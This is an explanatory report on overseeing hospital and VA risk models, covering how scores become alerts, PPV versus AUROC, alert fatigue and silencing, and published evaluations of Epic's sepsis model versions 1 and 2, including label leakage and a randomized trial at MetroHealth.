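# Oversight of Risk Models That Trigger Interventions on Hospital Patients and Veterans

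## How a risk score leads to an intervention, and how to measure it

Hospitals use risk models to identify patients who may need attention before staff would otherwise notice. A risk model is a formula or program that uses a patient's records to produce an estimated chance of a future event, or a score for it. On hospital wards, the event is usually sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, or general deterioration that leads to intensive care or death. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for veterans, scores its patients for suicide risk and also scores the overdose risk of those who take opioids. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI inside their electronic health records.

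For a risk score to help a patient, a nurse has to go to the bedside or a coordinator has to phone the veteran, and what they do then has to work. Anyone who oversees such a system, whether a hospital committee or a federal inspector, is therefore judging these steps as well as the model.

### From the record to the patient

The process starts with data from the patient's record, such as age, diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions. Entries can be missing or late. Some exist only because a doctor already suspects the event the model is meant to predict, and a model that relies on those entries adds little to what the doctor knows.

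The model computes a score from these entries. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the records company Epic, gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) points out that this score is not a probability. The VA's suicide model runs once a month and estimates each patient's chance of dying by suicide in the next 30 days (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025, *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*). A model can rank patients badly, or rank them well but still put everyone's risk too high or too low.

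The next step is to set a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert or puts the patient on a list. Each Epic customer chooses a cut-off score after local validation (testing the model on its own patients). The VA program instead lists the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores, whatever those scores are. If scores rise over the years, a fixed cut-off will flag more people, and somebody will probably notice the extra work. Nobody gets that warning with a fixed share, because the list stays the same length.

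An alert is a message to staff that a patient's score has crossed the threshold. It may be interruptive, halting the clinician's work on screen, or passive, like an icon she has to look for. It can reach the wrong person or come at a useless moment. Many hospitals also let staff mute alerts for a few hours, which can hide the warning that mattered. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on data from three hospitals around Boston. The sepsis model's ranking of patients, already weak when they judged it hour by hour, became little better than chance because early false alarms had silenced later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis.

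A clinician then decides whether to act on the alert. Dismissing or not following it is called an override, which may be a mistake or good judgment. If the clinician acts, the intervention may come too late or duplicate what the team was already doing. In the Boston data, the median warning was two hours for the sepsis cases that Epic's model detected. Some events can't be prevented even with warning, and when treatment does prevent one, the alert that prompted the treatment will look false in the records.

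### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose a hospital scores 10,000 patients and 300 of them develop sepsis. The base rate, the share of all scored patients who have the event, is 3%. If the model has a sensitivity of 60%, it flags 60% of the patients who get sepsis, giving 180 true alerts and missing 120 patients. If its specificity is 90%, it does not flag 90% of the 9,700 patients who do not get sepsis. The other 10% are 970 false alerts.

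Staff therefore receive 1,150 alerts, of which 180 are true. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the event, is 180 divided by 1,150, or about 16%. Turned upside down, this becomes the number needed to evaluate: staff must check about 6.4 alerts to find one true case. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the general formula:

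PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

When the base rate is small, the second term in the brackets is much larger than the first. Harris and colleagues found a monthly suicide rate of 2.85 in 100,000 among VA patients. If we round that to 3 in 100,000 and keep the same sensitivity and specificity, it takes ten million patients to yield 300 cases.

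| | Event in 3 of 100 | Event in 3 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Patients with the event | 300 | 300 |
| True alerts | 180 | 180 |
| Missed cases | 120 | 120 |
| False alerts | 970 | 999,970 |
| PPV | about 16% | about 0.02% |
| Alerts per true case | about 6.4 | about 5,600 |

A health service cannot follow up a million people to find 180 cases. It can raise the risk threshold to shorten the list, but it will then miss more cases. The VA's list of the 0.1% of patients with the highest risk scores still had a positive predictive value (PPV) of only 0.054% for death by suicide, and it left out about 98% of the suicide deaths.

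The figures in the sepsis column are realistic. Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's model on 31,951 hospital stays and found sepsis in 3.3% of them, a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a PPV of 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. They counted each stay once, using its peak score. Staff, however, receive alerts one at a time. When the researchers checked the same stays hour by hour for sepsis within the next eight hours, the PPV dropped to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. An overseer who receives a PPV therefore needs to know what the hospital counted to calculate it.

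Published studies often lead with another figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random patient with the event scores higher than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC covers every possible threshold and does not depend on the base rate, so a model can have a high AUROC and a low PPV. The Boston model that was wrong in six out of seven alerts had an AUROC of 0.86.

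*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found that the same risk scores had a higher AUROC but a lower PPV under one definition of sepsis than under another. The study compared scores from a locally trained copy of Epic's model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals with several official definitions. Under a definition common in research, 2.9% of patient encounters involved sepsis, and the model had an AUROC of 0.89 and a PPV of 11.4%. Under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 1.2% of encounters involved sepsis, and the AUROC rose to 0.94 while the PPV fell to 6.8%.

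In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, a model predicted suicide death within 90 days with an AUROC of 0.86. At a threshold that flagged half of the patients who died by suicide, clinicians would have had to evaluate about 1,440 patients for each one correctly flagged. The margin of error for that estimate is very large because there were few deaths.

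Researchers disagree about whether this makes the AUROC a bad measure. Romero-Brufau and colleagues call it misleading for early warning scores and compare two hypothetical scores on a 100-bed unit. The first has an AUROC of 0.93, catches 85% of cases and sends staff to 16 patients a day, about one in nine of whom is a true case. The second has an AUROC of only 0.88 and catches 70% of cases, but it sends staff to six patients a day, about one in three of whom is a true case. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject the word "misleading" because the AUROC is a proper measure of ranking. But they agree that no AUROC value shows a model to be useful. Both views give an overseer reason to ask for the PPV and sensitivity at the threshold in use.

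Measures of ranking, such as the AUROC, also don't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. In a well-calibrated model, 10% of the patients given a 10% risk have the event. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for ovarian cancer. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the cut-off for advanced surgery. The simplest check of calibration is to divide the number of events observed by the number predicted. For the cancer model, in 894 women, the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than predicted. The ratio can be 1 even when predicted risks are too high for some patients and too low for others, so Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of predicted against observed risk. Calibration drift is the loss of this agreement over time, as patients,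 care or record-keeping change.

### How many false alerts are too many

Whether a more sensitive alarm rule is worthwhile depends on how much work or harm each false alarm causes, so no statistic can settle it alone. On a 24-bed geriatric ward studied in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, such a rule would, every ten days, catch one more event and set off about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. Many wards would accept this if each alarm meant a two-minute look at the patient, but they might not if it meant a course of strong antibiotics.

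Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which weighs false alerts against true ones. A hospital that intervenes at a 10% risk is accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. At that ratio, the 970 false alerts in the sepsis example cancel out about 108 of the 180 true ones, leaving the equivalent of 72 true alerts. If the hospital will tolerate only four unnecessary interventions per necessary one, the same model's false alerts cancel out about 243 true ones, more than the 180 it produced, and the hospital would do better to switch the alerts off.

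Researchers on suicide prediction disagree about the same question. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.93. It then applied a hypothetical model, whose high-risk flag raises a patient's estimated odds of the event tenfold, to different groups. The model's PPV was 0.1% for suicide in the general population, 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm after such treatment. The paper concludes that such models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and that hospitals should assess the needs of everyone who comes in after self-harm. *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) argues that learning that a patient's risk is 5% or 10% instead of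 1% can still inform care, particularly when the response is as simple as a safety plan, a written list of steps for the patient to take in a crisis. Fanshawe and Fazel also would not let a score allocate treatment by itself, which narrows the disagreement. A flag that adds a phone call to ordinary care needs far less accuracy than one that decides who goes without treatment.

### Three questions that need three kinds of study

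Whether the model is accurate, whether staff act on it, and whether patients benefit are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare this to HIV testing, where measuring the accuracy of a blood test does not establish whether testing donated blood reduces infections.

A validation study measures a model's accuracy by comparing its scores with what later happened to the patients. The cleanest design is silent running, in which the model scores real patients but staff do not see the scores, so the alerts cannot change the outcome. Tuttle and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues both used this design, so neither study could show whether the alerts help anyone.

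Usage logs record each alert and how staff respond to it. They yield process measures, which count actions such as calls made or reviews completed. Researchers also use them to study alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alerts as their number, or the share of false ones, grows. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined more than a million reminders and some 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician became 30% less likely to accept any of them. The researchers considered whether clinicians were overloaded or had grown numb to alerts they had seen many times. The results favored overload, since responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. The reminders were about vaccines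 and routine tests, so it is only a reasonable guess that alerts from risk models work the same way.

Logs cannot show why a clinician dismissed an alert. Earlier research cited by Ancker and colleagues found override rates of 49% to 96%, with many of the overrides justified. The alert may have been a duplicate, or the doctor may have known something that the system did not record. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described clicking alerts away "automatically". Some of them also found alerts useful even when they dismissed them within moments, because they had already seen the reminder. A high override rate is a reason to investigate, but neither a high nor a low rate establishes whether the advice is good.

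Outcome monitoring tracks events such as deaths and suicide attempts to determine whether patients benefit. It requires a comparison with similar patients who did not get the program, which a randomized trial creates by random assignment. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the program, and hospitals adopt it one after another in random order until all have it. Lee, Middleton and Mahar (2024), in *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, recommend this design for programs that managers intend to roll out anyway. They warn that outcomes may also improve during the rollout for unrelated reasons, which the analysis has to account for.

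Without randomization, researchers use quasi-experimental methods such as difference-in-differences, which takes the change in outcomes over time among patients who got the program and subtracts the change among patients who did not. The result is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the program. According to *Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies* (Sutton, Francetic and colleagues, 2026), this assumption is harder to defend the longer the follow-up lasts.

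Effects on patients are hard to detect because they shrink at each step between the risk score and the outcome. If staff act on half of the 180 true sepsis alerts in the earlier example, and the team had already begun treatment in two thirds of those cases, the alert would lead to earlier care for 30 patients in 10,000. Earlier care would save only some of them. A hospital that watches its own death rate could easily miss an effect of that size, or mistake a chance drop in deaths for one.

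### The patients on the other end

These patients are poorly placed to object to a mistake. Many are acutely ill or in a mental health crisis, and others depend on a prescription that the flag may call into question. Most probably do not know that a model scored them, since the scoring runs in the background on everyone. The evidence on this is indirect. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports that 40% of surveyed patients at a safety-net health system had heard that AI can predict illness or death. The true share may well be lower, since the response rate was 5%. People appear to want to be told. In *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a survey of about 2,000 US adults, 63% said it was "very true" that notification about AI in their own care mattered to them.

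The intervention can also do harm. A false sepsis alert can lead to side effects from antibiotics the patient did not need. In the sepsis example, if doctors gave antibiotics to every flagged patient, more than five people without sepsis would receive them for each one who had it. A review of an opioid prescription can end with a patient losing the drug that made their chronic pain bearable. A call from a suicide prevention team may be welcome, or it may frighten or anger a veteran who had no suicidal thoughts and wonders what in their file prompted it.

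## Accuracy and alert burden of the Epic Sepsis Model

Many of the sepsis alerts in US hospitals come from the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic released version 1 in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before researchers outside the company had tested it adequately. In their tests, it missed most cases, and most of its alerts were false. Version 2, released in 2022, ranks patients by risk much better, but staff must still check many patients without sepsis for each one who has it.

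### Version 1 and the Michigan test of 2021

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each item in the record, such as a temperature, laboratory result or drug order, by a fixed weight and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty shrinks the weights during fitting so that the model relies less on chance patterns in the data. Epic built and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters (visits or stays). In Epic's own testing, it had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 and a PPV of 16%, according to *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021), a talk to Ohio hospitals.

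In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the hospital's threshold, a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so its positive predictive value was 843 ÷ 6,971, or about 12%, and staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* notes that this figure assumes they evaluated each patient only the first time the system alerted.

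All but 183 of the 843 had received timely antibiotics without help from the model. If the alert is meant to speed up treatment that would otherwise come late, staff had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one who could benefit.

Epic disputed the study, arguing in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. That is true, but Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's was within that range. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases.

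### An outcome and inputs that depended on doctors' suspicions

Developers build a model like this from past patients labeled as having had sepsis or not, with an onset time for each case. Epic took the labels from billing codes. Singh objected that hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. Epic set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model built this way learns to predict when doctors will recognize sepsis. If doctors overlook a case altogether, it is not labeled as sepsis, and the model is not penalized for missing it.

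Singh said that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts, and he did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. But hospitals want early warnings mainly for patients whose sepsis doctors have not yet recognized, and Epic's definition handled those patients worst.

The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which created a related problem that researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics, the score jumps at 2:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 4:00. In a validation study, this looks like a warning of an hour and 40 minutes, although it told the doctor nothing new.

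In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) recalculated the accuracy of version 1 after discarding the scores that came too late to help. They used data from 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (tests for bacteria in the blood) and lactate (a blood test for poor oxygen supply to the tissues) as signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

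| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before doctors acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggested in its headline that the tool "may be cribbing doctors' suspicions".

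The model's reliance on doctors' orders probably explains only part of its drop in accuracy. Any model has less data early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when the first of the four orders appeared, against 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of Epic's drop may therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting sepsis early from little data, with the reliance on doctors' orders accounting for the rest. Whatever the cause, version 1 gave Michigan's doctors almost no information they did not already have.

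Researchers at another health system similarly wrote that the model seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had recognized and acted on it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. Epic replied that its model had been the most accurate of the scores the researchers compared. Both statements can be correct, since the study compared the model with older bedside scores, and a model can be more accurate than those and still alert late.

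The model's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. The number of alerts can also change quickly at a single hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts surged at the start of the pandemic.

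### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic changed both the method and the predicted outcome for version 2. The new model uses 66 inputs and gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The developers dropped the billing codes and trained it on Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Hospitals can also retrain the model on data from their own past patients, which is called fine-tuning or localization.

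*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each system had fine-tuned the model, and the researchers collected data from the time it went live. Of the encounters, 7,401 (3.3%) met the definition of sepsis. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold that would flag 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

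| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
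| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model did better than version 1 at all four sites and at every threshold. The sites had all used version 1 before, and it kept scoring the same patients in the background. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity was between 7% and 14%.

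Version 2 also depends less on what doctors have already noticed. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC at each site fell by no more than 0.03. In the cases the model caught, its median lead over the doctors was 1.4 to 7.1 hours. These figures may overstate the model's performance somewhat, because its alerts were live and could have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. The share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch to version 2, which makes a large distortion less likely.

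A hospital can find the right alert threshold only through local validation, because another hospital's setting may not suit it. A score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory. Had Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would have flagged fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer, and nothing on the screen would have warned staff.

Wong and colleagues think the sites differed partly because the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those that start on the ward. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Another likely reason is the mix of patients. The median visit at Emory and MetroHealth lasted only about five hours, so many of the people scored there were probably never ill enough to need a bed. They are comparatively easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis, which raises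 the AUROC but does not raise the PPV to the same degree. OHSU had a lower AUROC than MetroHealth, but its PPV was higher because sepsis was more than three times as common at OHSU.

The last row of the table also needs explanation. In the first hour after arrival, scores for patients without a complete blood count are unreliable, and Epic advises hospitals to ignore them. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining 70% means the model flagged about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases in time. An early warning could do little for someone who already has sepsis on arrival or soon after, so these exclusions are not quite the same as missed cases. But a hospital would be wrong to assume that the 60% sensitivity applies to every patient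 from the moment of arrival.

### Counting stays or counting scores

The PPV of 13% to 26% in that study is for whole encounters. When Wong and colleagues used the same model and patients but judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, the PPV was 3% to 5%. With a limit of four hours, it was 2% to 4%, or between 24 and 69 alerts for each true one.

A hypothetical example shows why encounter-level and prediction-level analyses give different results. A patient's score rises above the threshold on Monday at noon and stays there until she develops sepsis on Wednesday at noon. In an encounter-level analysis, she counts as one success because her score crossed the threshold before sepsis began. In a prediction-level analysis, each score counts separately. The model produces one every 15 minutes, so she has 192 high scores over the two days. The 48 from the last 12 hours count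 as correct, and the other 144 count as false because they came more than 12 hours before sepsis. A second patient who has high scores for the same two days but never develops sepsis counts as one false alert in the encounter-level analysis and 192 in the prediction-level one.

Tuttle and colleagues, who found a similar gap in Boston, argue that counting by stay also biases the comparison in the model's favor. For patients with sepsis, they and others use the highest score in a period just before onset and discard earlier false alarms, while for everyone else they use the highest score from the whole stay. Most patients without sepsis go home quickly, which leaves little time for a false alarm. Their median stay in Boston was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

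The gap between per-stay and per-prediction AUROC was much wider in Boston (0.86 versus 0.62) than at the four health systems. Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard model without fine-tuning, and they calculated its accuracy separately for each hour after admission, then averaged the results. Both choices may have contributed to the wider gap.

Counting by prediction makes the result depend on the time limit. If the limit is 12 hours, a warning 13 hours ahead counts as false, even though a doctor might welcome it. Which figure is better depends on how the hospital uses the score. If a team reviews a watchlist and decides once about each patient, the number of encounters per case is close to its real workload, and Wong and colleagues consider four to eight alerts per case useful for that purpose. If the system pages a nurse each time a score is high, the prediction-level figure will be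 closer to what the nurse experiences.

### Three definitions of sepsis

No blood test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers labeling thousands of records must turn a definition into rules that a computer can apply. In an April 2026 study, Dutta and colleagues checked the same scores against three sets of rules. The scores came from a silent run of version 2 of the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, while the health system was still deciding whether to use it. They had trained this version on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023, and it scored patients in 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024.

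The Sepsis-3 criteria require a culture, antibiotics and a decline in organ function. The Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1), the basis for hospital quality reporting, requires at least two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, plus organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis nationally, requires a culture, a sustained course of antibiotics and organ dysfunction. The Sepsis-3 criteria identify more possible infections than the Adult Sepsis Event but are less specific.

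The model's AUROC was higher under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, but its PPV was lower. Both were lowest under the Adult Sepsis Event, at 0.85 and 5.9%. The median warning was 4.5 hours under SEP-1, 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3 and 1.4 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event. An accurate report to an overseer could therefore show excellent ranking and a long warning under SEP-1, or weaker ranking and a short warning under the Adult Sepsis Event. Differences in how sepsis is defined probably also explain part of the disagreement over version 1. Another group, which identified sepsis by billing codes as Epic had, found an AUROC of 0.83 for that version, far above Michigan's 0.63.

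Even studies that use the Sepsis-3 definition apply it differently. Wong and colleagues measured organ function with a detailed score that includes laboratory results, while Tuttle and colleagues used a short bedside version. Dutta and colleagues counted sepsis as starting at the first culture or antibiotic, and Wong and colleagues at the moment the patient first met all the criteria. A difference of a few hours in the start time changes both how much warning an alert gives and how many alerts count as true.

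The definition of sepsis also affects the test for label leakage. Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy under Sepsis-3 when they discarded scores recorded after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But their version of Sepsis-3 dates the start of a case from a culture or an antibiotic, so there was little left to discard for patients with sepsis. The result under SEP-1 is more informative because that definition does not depend on those orders, and the AUROC fell only slightly. When they instead discarded scores recorded after the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 dropped to 0.75. A measure of precision also rose, which suggests that this restriction changed which patients they were comparing. The evidence from Mass General Brigham therefore supports the claim that version 2 relies less on doctors' suspicions, but more weakly than it first appears.

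Sepsis-3 may not mark the right moment for judging how early a warning comes. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centers read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. If doctors on a ward acted that early, a warning 3.4 hours before onset would usually come after treatment had begun. However, clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case in a survey than during a busy shift, and the warnings that Wong and colleagues measured against real orders suggest that alerts could still help in some cases.

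The silent run also showed that easy cases raised the overall AUROC. About 68% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits by people who then went home, and only 0.3% of those had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for this group, the model flagged 36% of them, and about one in five of the flagged patients had sepsis. Accuracy was also lower in settings with more intensive care. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

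Age had a similar effect in Boston. Tuttle and colleagues found that a threshold of 25 flagged about 32% of patients over 69 without sepsis, but less than 1% of those under 34. It caught 67% of sepsis cases in the older group and only 35% in the younger one. Using a single threshold therefore produces many false alerts for older patients and misses most cases in young adults.

Raising the threshold does not by itself solve the problem of false alerts. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV never exceeded 50%, even at scores that very few patients reached. The model had a positive net benefit only at low risk thresholds, which suit responses so harmless that a hospital would accept many unnecessary ones. Dutta and colleagues also judged its calibration relatively poor.

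### Silencing repeated alerts

Hospitals can reduce alert volume by silencing further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence at all four health systems, the total number of alerts fell substantially, but the PPV stayed low.

With an eight-hour silence, the 192 high scores of the made-up patient from earlier become six alerts, at noon, 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. on each of the two days. That is far more bearable for the nurse, but only the last alert, at 4 a.m. on Wednesday, comes within 12 hours of sepsis. The patient who never develops sepsis also produces six alerts, all of them false. Silencing removes both true and false alerts and adds no information that would help anyone tell them apart.

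Silencing alerts can also hide the one that matters, as it did in the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues. A hospital could let a sharp rise in the score override the silencing, but it would have to test that rule on its own data first.

Making the alerts more accurate requires additional information. Wong and colleagues suggest getting it from a quick check by a bedside nurse or a team huddle before treatment starts. These steps take staff time, which should be counted as part of the alert burden.

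### The pooled result, and the hospitals still on version 1

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), by researchers at Northwell Health in New York, pooled 22 independent studies of Epic's models, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.79 for Epic's general deterioration model and 0.70 for its readmission model. For three of the five models, including the sepsis model, the pooled figure was below the entire range Epic had reported.

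Epic answered that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models, and it cited the validation at four health systems as evidence for the current one. The objection is fair for version 2, because the search for studies ended in August 2025, before the large tests of 2026 came out. Accuracy also varied widely around the average. Version 1 alone ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, so a hospital cannot infer its own accuracy from a pooled figure for either version.

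But version 1 is still in use. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 health care organizations were using it in May 2025, compared with 78 on version 2. It told Wong and colleagues that by August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had version 2, while more than 100 organizations still ran version 1. Epic's published count for version 1 covers organizations, not hospitals, but those on version 2 had nearly eight hospitals each on average. If the others are of similar size, several hundred hospitals were still using version 1 that summer. Some will have switched since then, but the poor results from Michigan and the advice to measure accuracy locally remain relevant to the rest.

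### Whether patients benefit

The best evidence of benefit comes from version 1. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital system in Cleveland, ran the model silently for nine months before showing its alerts to staff. Tarabichi, a lung specialist there, reports that a score of 5 or more identified 89.5% of the patients with a suspected infection who later died or spent at least three days in intensive care. The positive predictive value was 27%. In 54% of cases the alert would have come before the first antibiotics, which persuaded the hospital that alerts could lead to earlier treatment. The hospital did not know whether they would help in practice, and feared that they would irritate or exhaust its staff, so it decided to test them in a randomized trial.

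Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* that from August to December 2019, the last digit of a patient's internal ID number determined whether emergency department staff saw the alert. For half of the patients, a flag appeared on the department's patient-tracking board and the system notified a pharmacist. For the other half, the system only recorded the alert. The flag showed no number because the team wanted it to be as simple as a positive test result.

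The trial included 598 patients. Those with a visible flag received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for those without one. Over 28 days, patients with a visible flag spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. Both differences were statistically significant. Doctors did not give antibiotics or fluids to more patients in the visible-flag group, so the faster treatment did not come from treating everyone. In that group, 13 of 285 patients died in the hospital (4.6%), compared with 25 of 313 in the other group (8.0%). That difference is large, but with so few deaths it could be due to chance.

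At Michigan, the model could not identify sepsis before doctors suspected it, yet it sped up treatment at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The settings differed, because MetroHealth used the model only in the emergency department, where sepsis is easier to detect. But Tarabichi puts more weight on the fact that the trial tested what the alert added to the work of doctors, nurses and pharmacists, not the model in isolation. An alert can prompt the pharmacist to act even when the doctor already suspects sepsis. The median time from the order to the first dose fell from 0.7 hours to 0.4, and a better prediction would not explain that part of the gain.

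The trial is good evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but every patient in the flagged group got both the flag and the pharmacist, so it is weak evidence for how much the model itself contributed. A cruder trigger, such as the first order for a blood culture, might have worked as well if it had also summoned a pharmacist. The trial took place in one emergency department, and the staff knew which patients had a flag. An Epic executive interviewed in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* said the trial ended early because the workflow seemed so effective, and trials stopped for that reason tend to overstate the benefit.

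The other evidence consists largely of before-and-after comparisons. Epic responded to the 2024 Michigan study by saying that other organizations had published on the model's positive effect on patients, as quoted in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). One such study, by Cull and colleagues in 2023, found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. Epic has also cited customers who reported a 20.6% fall in sepsis deaths.

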